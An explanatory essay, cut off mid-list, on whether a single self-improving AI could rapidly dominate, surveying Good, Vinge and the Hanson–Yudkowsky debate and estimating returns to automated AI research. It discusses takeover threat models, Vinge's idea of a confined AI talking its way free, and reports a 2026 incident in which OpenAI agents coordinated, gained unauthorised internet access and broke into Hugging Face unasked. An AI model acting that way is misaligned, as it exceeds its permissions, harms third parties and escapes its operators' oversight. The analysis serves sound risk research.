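# Could one self-improving AI come to dominate alone, and quickly?

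## What the claim says and what has to be estimated to judge it

A recurring claim in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a single AI able to improve its own design could quickly go from roughly human ability to having power that nobody else could resist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the claim its best-known form around 2000. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued against it since 1998.

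For most of that time, people argued about the claim by analogy, because no AI could do AI research. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. So researchers can now try to measure parts of the claim.

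### From Good's machine to the 2008 debate

The argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

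That last step is weaker than it sounds. Even if humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, and that AI can then build another of the same level, this does not imply that either the humans or the AI can go on improving without limit, as J. S. Hall pointed out. Whether each generation adds more than the one before is an empirical question. Good also did not say how long the explosion would take or that one machine would end up ahead of all others.

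His phrase has since gained a more usable meaning. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. If better algorithms, code and data alone produce the acceleration, with the stock of chips held fixed, it is a software intelligence explosion.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and added a prediction about speed. He expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought the human era would be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first of them appeared. He also thought that confining such a machine would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have years to devise "helpful advice" that happens to free it. But he did not tie these predictions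 to one laboratory. His routes to superhuman intelligence included computer networks that become intelligent as a whole, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain.

Vinge's word for the end product is a Power, a mind so far beyond humans that they could not resist it. The word does not appear in that essay. Yudkowsky (1998) used it in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, an email to a futurist mailing list, and traced "Powers of pure AI" to Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A Power need not be hostile. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled that in his first enthusiasm he had been sure that "the Powers will be ethical".

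Yudkowsky added a mechanism, the seed AI. The term dates back to at least 1999, though writers often date it to 2001. In *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence for the next redesign, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create fast new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision).

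Recursive self-improvement is the general name for a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. A seed AI is the purest case. The term also covers a company whose current models write code for its next models, even though no program rewrites itself. This looser arrangement is the form that exists today.

In a discussion on the same mailing list, which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve in part, Yudkowsky thought that a large project could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given enough computing power, and that the great change would come "somewhere between one hour and one year later". The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a narrower range. It defines a "hard takeoff" as the passage from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours", with AIs of near-human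 ability existing only briefly, if at all. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes the opposite, a soft takeoff, as a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. The strong form of the claim therefore concerns hours, days or weeks, and evidence that the next ten years will bring very fast progress is not by itself evidence for it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this claim in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff. Hanson restated the claim as the business plan of an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps everything important to itself, and it uses the tools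 to improve each other until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He himself pictured broad growth, in which useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community and the gains are shared across it. Yudkowsky's answer emphasized how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and human teams with clever tools had not.

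### Four claims that travel together

The sentence "one AI will take over quickly" contains four claims:

- Progress is fast: AI improves by years' worth within months or less.
- Progress is local: most of the improvement happens inside one project, and the others fall behind.
- One agent ends up on top: some single actor, whether a company, a state or an AI, can impose its will on everyone else.
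- The AI acts without human backing: it pursues power on its own account, and no government or firm is using it as an instrument.

People who know the subject well still mix these up. In 2008 Hanson wrote about one competitor dominating all others and called this a worry about "friendliness". Yudkowsky immediately objected that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still leave people alone, and that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

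Progress can be fast without being local. When Vinge ranked his own scenarios in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning one spread over a great many small connected systems. No project leads in that scenario, because the change happens everywhere at once.

A local lead does not always lead to dominance. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals working versions of the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. His group was years ahead of everyone else in its field and had a plan for improving itself, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson cited the case as evidence against the UberTool story, and it does show that a group with this kind of lead can still fail. It is weaker evidence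 about self-improving AI, because Engelbart's tools did not change the mental abilities of the people who used them.

One agent can also come to dominate by using an entirely obedient AI. Chan and colleagues describe a state that uses an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Humans would give the orders throughout, so the danger would lie in what they want, and it would remain even if every technical problem of controlling AI were solved.

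AI agents have already acted without human backing, and this has not led to domination. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, all without being asked to. The episode is evidence that AI agents can pursue ends their operators did not set, but we can infer very little from it about whether one of them could overpower the world.

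The full claim requires all four parts, and most findings bear on only one. For example, a report that programmers at a leading company now finish their work in half the time is relevant to fast progress, but by itself it doesn't make locality, dominance or independence more or less likely.

### What AI research consists of

How fast AI could improve AI depends on the steps involved in the work. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a new way of training a model or a new source of practice problems. Someone writes the code. The team tries the idea on a small model, reads the results, drops most of what it tried and combines the rest. Periodically it does a full training run, which can take three months or more, and then adjusts the finished model with further training that uses less compute. AI can take over some of these steps earlier than others. Code is easy to delegate because running it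 quickly shows whether it works, but it is harder to check a decision about which of forty promising ideas should get a large share of next month's chips.

All of this uses computation, or "compute". Training compute is used to make a model, running compute (which specialists call inference) is used to have the finished model answer questions or do work, and experiment compute is used to test research ideas. The distinction matters because a chip that is running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they split their research spending between human staff, experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers, because outsiders cannot estimate the strength of the feedback without those figures.

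Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the best method needed 1,000 units of computation for a certain test score last year and needs 250 units for the same score this year, efficiency has quadrupled, or doubled twice. The gain came from better ideas, code and data rather than from new chips.

When the researchers are themselves AIs, a gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce. If a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers and someone discovers how to run the same AI with half the computation, the laboratory will have 20,000 of them on the same chips as soon as it installs the new version. The larger workforce can then look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in this work, at running costs like today's, the compute of one leading developer could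 sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. That estimate depends heavily on those conditions being met. The debate has moved towards software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while a better chip has to wait for factories and construction that take years.

### The worksheet

For a long time nobody could estimate any of this. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, which found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

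An exchange from 1998 shows what was missing. Yudkowsky had offered an illustration in which computers as capable as humans take two years to double the speed of computers. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing speed is infinite. Hanson replied that if the world doubled the number of people in computer research next year, he would not expect hardware to double in half the time. Yudkowsky conceded that he had meant an illustration of feedback and no technical argument. What neither of them had was a measurement of how much faster technology improves when research effort grows. Economists and AI researchers have since begun to produce such measurements.

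The table below divides the claim into seven questions about such quantities. The right-hand column gives the answer to each that would make a rapid takeover by one AI more likely.

| Question | What to estimate | Answer that favours the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does AI research done by AI speed itself up? | Returns to research effort (*r*): how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | *r* above 1 once AI does all the research |
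| 2. What could hold the process back? | How far progress depends on experiments, data, tasks that AI does badly and steps that simply take time | No obstacle bites until AI is far beyond human ability |
| 3. How strong is the process now? | How much faster AI research goes with AI help than without it | A large and growing gain in finished research, beyond a gain in code written |
| 4. How fast and how far would software progress go? | The time per doubling, and the number of doublings before efficiency reaches its limits | Many doublings within weeks |
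| 5. What do chips, factories and robots add? | How long they take to build, and how much AI shortens that time | Hardware arrives soon enough to extend the software gains |
| 6. Do rivals keep pace? | The lag: how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level | A lag longer than the explosion itself |
| 7. Would a lead amount to control? | What the leader could do to others before they responded | A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that allows complete world domination |

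Fast progress depends mainly on questions 1 to 5, locality on question 6 and dominance on question 7. The answer to question 7 depends partly on whether the AI has human backing, because an AI that has to get chips, money and allies on its own starts from a worse position than one whose government provides them.

Estimating a probability for each question separately and multiplying them can give a badly wrong result, because several of the answers depend on the same unknown facts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the first, intelligence is a very powerful input to everything, and each of the seven answers has a 90% chance of favouring the claim. In the second, it is a weak input, and each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each question separately will give each answer a 50% chance, and multiplying the seven gives 0.8%. The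 correct figure is about thirty times higher. If the world is of the first kind, the chance that all seven answers favour the claim is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and there is a 50% chance that it is of that kind, which gives about 24%.

Multiplying separate estimates of fast progress and a secure lead can also make the combination look likelier than it is. If testing a new idea takes enormous amounts of compute, software progress will be slower, but whoever owns the most chips will be harder to catch. Needing less compute for experiments would speed up progress but also let a rival with modest resources join in. To the extent that experiments decide the outcome, fast progress and a secure lead exclude each other.

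Hardware complicates the estimate because it is partly an alternative route to further progress. Software progress that stalls on its own might resume when AI-designed chips arrive, so an unfavorable answer to question 4 does not rule out the claim. Such an answer does make a takeover within days much less plausible, because factories take a long time to build.

Some answers also change the meaning of others. At today's pace, a rival three months behind the leader is three months of progress behind. If the leader's progress becomes ten times faster and the rival still needs three months to catch up, the gap equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If the rival speeds up too, it may close the same gap in weeks. The significance of a lag therefore depends on the speed of progress, so the sound way to use the worksheet is to estimate each answer under one set of assumptions about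 the earlier answers, then repeat the estimate under the other possible sets.

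## Estimating whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up

When AI improves AI, progress can speed up, stay steady, or slow down because the remaining improvements are harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to frame this quantitatively, in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses thought to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more, and the pace depends on how much thought it gains for each unit it puts in. The philosopher David Chalmers had already proposed a similar condition, that a given increase in a system's intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

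### Returns on reinvestment, and Bostrom's ratio

Yudkowsky introduced the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium bricks and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and each neutron can split another atom. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the length of a round matters as much as the return per round. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

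He then sketched three cases for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. For example, if 1,000 units of thought return only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units, then adding those to the original 1,000 and trying again returns 6.915. The next attempt also returns 6.915, so reinvesting the gains achieves almost nothing.

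In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Each AI contributes a tiny part of total progress, and growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the third case, the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because the AI can rewrite its software or buy or steal time on existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

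Yudkowsky favoured the third case, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer. He also pointed out that people invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own equivalent of a brain, so he expected its growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

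This evidence is limited because evolution and engineering work under different constraints. Natural selection acts on small random changes, takes a generation to test each one, and requires every intermediate form to survive and reproduce. A larger brain also needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. Engineers have none of these problems, but they have to pay for experiments and usually need some understanding of what they are changing. An improvement that was easy for evolution could be very hard for a laboratory, or the reverse.

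Elapsed time is also a poor measure of evolutionary effort. If intelligence became more useful to our ancestors once they had tools and language, selection for it grew stronger, and intelligence could have improved at a steady pace even as further improvement became harder. The argument also faces a selection effect, because any species able to ask the question descends from a lineage in which intelligence kept rising, however rare such lineages are. Yudkowsky knew of these problems and discussed the comparison with engineering and the selection effect in separate sections. He called his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is some evidence against the fizzle, but it doesn't supply a number for AI research.

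Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), put the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply nearly all the optimization power, and later the AI supplies most of it. If optimization power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. For the doublings to get shorter, recalcitrance has to fall or optimization power has to grow more than in proportion to intelligence.

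The ratio helps show where people disagree. Someone who expects a slow rise can believe that an AI would put enormous effort into improving itself, but that recalcitrance would climb even faster. Neither quantity has a unit of measurement, so we can't use the ratio to determine who is right.

### The growth model

Economists had a formula with the same structure and with quantities they could try to measure. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer chips, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, including data on software. In the form that Chan and colleagues use for AI, it is

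dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is software quality. If we set *A* at 1 for the methods of 2024, and the methods of 2025 reach the same performance with a third of the training compute, then *A* is 3 in 2025.
- dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment.
- *E* is research effort, for example the number of researchers, adjusted for skill.
- *λ* (lambda) is how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
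- *β* (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a team of fixed size keeps doubling *A* at regular intervals. If *β* is 1, each doubling takes that team twice as long as the previous one.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

This is effort divided by difficulty, much like Bostrom's ratio. While humans do the research, *E* grows for outside reasons such as hiring. If it grows at a steady rate, the growth of *A* settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which means that *λ* times the growth rate of *E* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

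growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E = λ ÷ β = r

*r* measures the returns to research effort. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* equals the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative effort doubles. We can therefore estimate *r* from the history of a field in which no AI did any research.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The number of AI researchers then rises in step with how efficiently they run, so *E* is proportional to *A*, and apart from a constant the growth rate becomes

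A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of *A* increases with *A* if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, so the process speeds up only if the doubled workforce then produces more than one further doubling of quality.

The table shows an invented example in which *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

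| *r* | Length of five successive doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 | 23 |
| 1.9 | 6.0, 3.2, 1.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 12 |

With *r* at 0.8, AI still improves AI, and software quality rises 32-fold in a little over three years, but each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With *r* at exactly 1, the larger workforce and the greater difficulty cancel out, so the pace stays constant. Progress accelerates without outside help only when *r* is above 1.

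The economists' condition that *r* be above 1 is stronger than Yudkowsky's condition that *k* be above 1, because it means that each doubling takes less time than the last. Fermi's pile had a *k* above 1 but doubled at regular intervals, so it behaved like the row where *r* equals 1.

Yudkowsky's 1998 illustration, in which computer speed doubles at ever-shorter intervals, is a special case of the formula with *λ* at 1 and *β* at 0. It assumes that doubling the effort always doubles the speed of progress and that ideas never get harder to find. Hanson in effect objects that *λ* is below 1.

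Ideas have been getting harder to find in every field anyone has studied, but full automation could still matter a great deal because the research workforce could grow so fast. Chan and colleagues point out that at the current pace of efficiency improvements, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Diminishing returns that look severe when the workforce grows by a few percent a year may not be enough to stop such a fast expansion.

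The formula also implies that software quality would become infinite in a finite time if *r* stayed above 1. This is impossible because real chips run at finite speeds and some problems have to be solved in sequence, so *r* has to drop below 1 at some point. A measured value above 1 therefore means that acceleration could start, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration would last.

### What the measurements give

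The basic way to estimate *r* is to divide the number of times a field's software efficiency doubled by the number of times its research effort doubled. If efficiency grew 64-fold (six doublings) while effort grew 16-fold (four doublings), *r* is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Researchers with year-by-year data can also fit the formula statistically, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. If they have only an average growth rate, they can use the Bayesian method, starting with a broad range of plausible values and narrowing it with whatever data exist.

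Computer chess has the best data on research output. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024 and measured how much less computation later versions needed to play at the same strength. Efficiency rose fairly steadily, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. The estimate of *r* is about 0.83, which would mean that automated research slows down. Research input is harder to define, even in chess, because one could count only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base.

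The main estimates for AI itself come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They took the rate of software progress from earlier studies of how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance had fallen. As a stand-in for research effort, they used the number of papers published in the field each year, from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, the central estimate of *r* is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, the interval is too wide to rule out much, running from 0.38 to 2.71.

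Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared efficiency doubling times in several areas of AI with the growth of research inputs and estimated that *r* is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2 from computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected these figures and added his own estimate of 1.07, which relies mainly on how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. He measured research effort by the growth in staff at the leading AI companies since late 2022, about 2.4-fold a year.

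| Estimate | Field or type of data | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
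| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none | 1 to 4 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, while Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a published standard error of 0.15.

The rows are not fully independent. Anson Ho is an author of the chess estimate and two others, Davidson is an author of two, and Tadepalli took his staff figure partly from Ho and Whitfill. The estimate for language models, 1.89, is the most directly relevant to today's AI and the highest central estimate, but its data are much poorer than those for chess. It relies on a single average growth rate and assumes that progress was constant, whereas the chess estimate uses an eleven-year record of efficiency. However, Stockfish is one narrow program, and there is no particular reason to expect ideas for improving a chess engine to run out at the same rate as ideas for improving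 a general AI.

A more basic problem is that the available measures of research effort often fail a minimum test proposed by Erdil and colleagues. The formula should fit the history better with the measure than with *λ* set to zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. Software quality and the number of researchers have both risen fairly smoothly, and two such curves will give a ratio whether or not one caused the other. A convincing test would need a period in which research effort changed suddenly and software progress responded.

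### Where the estimates go wrong

Estimates that measure research effort by counting papers or authors miss some of the relevant work. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. These connections are now common in language models, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves that work out. Counts also miss many people at AI companies who build models without publishing anything.

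Leaving people out does not necessarily distort *r*, because the calculation uses the growth rate of research effort, not its level. Suppose software quality doubled six times while the number of authors in a field doubled four times, which gives an *r* of 1.5. If the number of all contributors, including those in neighbouring fields, doubled only three times, the true *r* is 2. If it doubled six times, the true *r* is 1. Ho and Whitfill think their estimates based on AI companies are more likely to be too low than too high, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. But they note that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the largest scale.

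When a field expands very quickly, new researchers may also be less productive on average than existing ones. Research effort then grows more slowly than headcount, so a calculation that uses headcount understates *r*.

A second error is to confuse training efficiency with running efficiency. The step from *A* to *E* in the model works exactly if *A* measures running efficiency, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number of them. But most published estimates use training efficiency. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to train a model, and the finished model takes as much compute to run as before, the laboratory has no additional AI researchers. It can use the savings to train a better model, but the effect then depends on how many ordinary researchers the better one is worth. The usual assumption is that this value rises in direct proportion to the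 training compute saved, and nobody has good evidence for that.

The proportion could be higher or lower. Chan and colleagues note that even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case more capable models add more than the assumption allows. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill write that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an *r* that measured intelligence might be lower.

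Estimates of *r* from Tadepalli's sources depend heavily on the choice of measure. One source infers from the prices of openly available models that the computation needed to run an AI at a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Dividing that figure by the growth in staff gives an *r* of about 1.36. An estimate from training compute gives about 1.15. Tadepalli pooled these with two others to get 1.07. He warned that the price data cover a few models over a short period, April 2024 to November 2025, that does not match the period of the staff figures.

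One of the other two sources gives an *r* of only 0.1, and it illustrates what is probably the most serious flaw in all these estimates. They come from years in which the compute used for training was growing very quickly, and some software improvements help much more at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves relatively little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. Its advantage over older designs grew each time developers moved to larger runs, and a standard measurement counts that growth as software progress even if nobody had a new idea.

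Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to separate the two effects by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest scales. According to Tadepalli's account, they explained a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, or 11.4 of the 12.8 doublings, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

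Software progress would not necessarily come close to stopping if compute stopped growing. A laboratory that kept its present chips could still train at today's very large scale and discover a new design that works especially well there. But it would lose the extra benefit that old ideas gain from larger and larger runs. So 0.1 is better understood as a lower bound for *r* than as an estimate. Still, the correction clearly lowers the estimates of *r*, and because the central estimates are so close to 1, even a small correction could change the answer.

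Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes compute explicitly. They treated research effort as a combination of staff and experiment compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. In continuous growth rates the calculation is

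1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here *r* is the return when research labour and compute grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only research labour grows, which on the same assumptions reduces *r* by two thirds. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision falls to 0.42, both too low to produce acceleration. The size of the reduction depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for compute, and the two-thirds figure assumes that the companies' spending on each input reflects its usefulness.

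Some omissions work in the other direction. Most estimates leave out training after the main run and the software that lets a model use tools. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also have sped up software progress, and estimates that assume a constant growth rate would miss this. And AIs doing research might learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, which would make compute less of a constraint for them than it has been for human researchers.

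The speed of an explosion depends on *λ* and *β* separately, so even a correct *r* would not determine it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. However, a review of many earlier studies, cited by Erdil and colleagues, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still about right. With their estimates, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 31%. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is almost the same, but each doubling raises the pace by only 15%.

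Given this evidence, a reasonable entry for the first row of the worksheet is a central value of about 1, with a range from roughly 0.5 to 2.5. In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, *r* exceeds 1 in 56% of cases. That figure leaves out experiment compute, so the odds are lower if experiments are essential. Tadepalli also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, a separate condition that *r* does not cover. The evidence is too weak to support confidence in either direction, including confidence that *r* is well below 1.

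### Shrinking gains on a test with a ceiling

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI progress already shows diminishing returns of the kind that rule out an intelligence explosion. He cites scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models that covers subjects from law to mathematics. The yearly improvement fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. If AI were improving itself, he reasons, each further gain should cost less.

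Because no model can score more than 100% on an exam, gains in points have to shrink near the top of the scale, whatever is happening to the returns on research. Suppose a model scores 44% and its successor scores 60.1%, a gain of 16.1 points. The share of wrong answers falls from 56% to 39.9%, a reduction of 29%. Now suppose a later model scores 88% and its successor 91.6%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The share of wrong answers falls from 12% to 8.4%, a reduction of 30%. The two steps are about equally large when measured by the reduction in wrong answers, but the second gain in points is less than a quarter of the first. If some of the official answers are wrong, the real ceiling is below 100% and gains start to shrink earlier.

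A better way to use an exam is to fix a score and measure how much computation a model needs to reach it, because that amount can keep falling for a long time. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because hardware improved.

Changing only the measure of output reverses the conclusion. El Louadi's spending figures amount to 2.3 doublings between 2020 and 2025. If training efficiency tripled each year, as Ho and Whitfill assume for language models, it doubled 7.9 times over the same period, and *r* would be about 3.5. That estimate is also unreliable, because the spending totals are a poor measure of research effort. They can include chips bought at rising prices and work unrelated to the software behind language models. But the comparison shows that the pessimistic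 result comes from using MMLU scores to measure output.

Even with a better benchmark, evidence that progress takes more effort each year would not by itself show that *r* is low, because the growth model already includes diminishing returns, through *β*. All the estimates in the table, including those above 1, allow for research getting harder. One has to compare how fast the difficulty rises with how fast an automated workforce would grow.

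El Louadi also observes that performance has followed smooth trends as compute increased, with no sudden upward bend that would mark the start of self-improvement. That is accurate for the period he covers, but the model also implies smooth trends for any value of *r* as long as humans do the research and their numbers grow steadily. As late as March 2026, AI completed only about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues report. Data from 2020 to 2025 therefore come almost entirely from before the feedback could have had much effect, and smooth trends in that period are about as likely if *r* is 0.7 as if it is 1.5.

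## Checking what could hold the process back

Even if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates only if adding researchers is enough to produce more research. AI researchers also need chips to test ideas, training data, time, and someone to do the parts of the job they can't. If one of these stays scarce while the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold, most of the new researchers will be waiting for it.

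Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome these obstacles, but their evidence is uneven. For compute, they rely on one statistical study with two opposite results. For tasks that are hard to automate, they rely on theoretical models, and for processes that simply take time, they say direct evidence is lacking.

### Chips for experiments

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. AI then raises the number of researchers to 100,000, but the number of chips stays the same, so the laboratory can still run only 100 experiments a week. The additional researchers can choose those experiments more carefully, design them better and get more out of the results. How much faster the laboratory makes progress depends on how far this makes up for the experiments it can't run.

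In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to answer the title's question by estimating the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) between research compute and research labour, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and firms respond by using 2% more compute per employee, *σ* is 2. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1, meaning that a large amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it is below 1. If *σ* is zero, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a haulage company needs one driver per lorry.

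Their formula for research effort is

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows what the formula implies if *γ* is one half, compute stays fixed, and only the research workforce grows.

| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the workforce | With 1,000 times the workforce |
|---|---|---|
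| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With *σ* at 0.5, even an infinite workforce would only double research effort. This changes the condition for acceleration completely:

- If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still that *r* exceeds 1.
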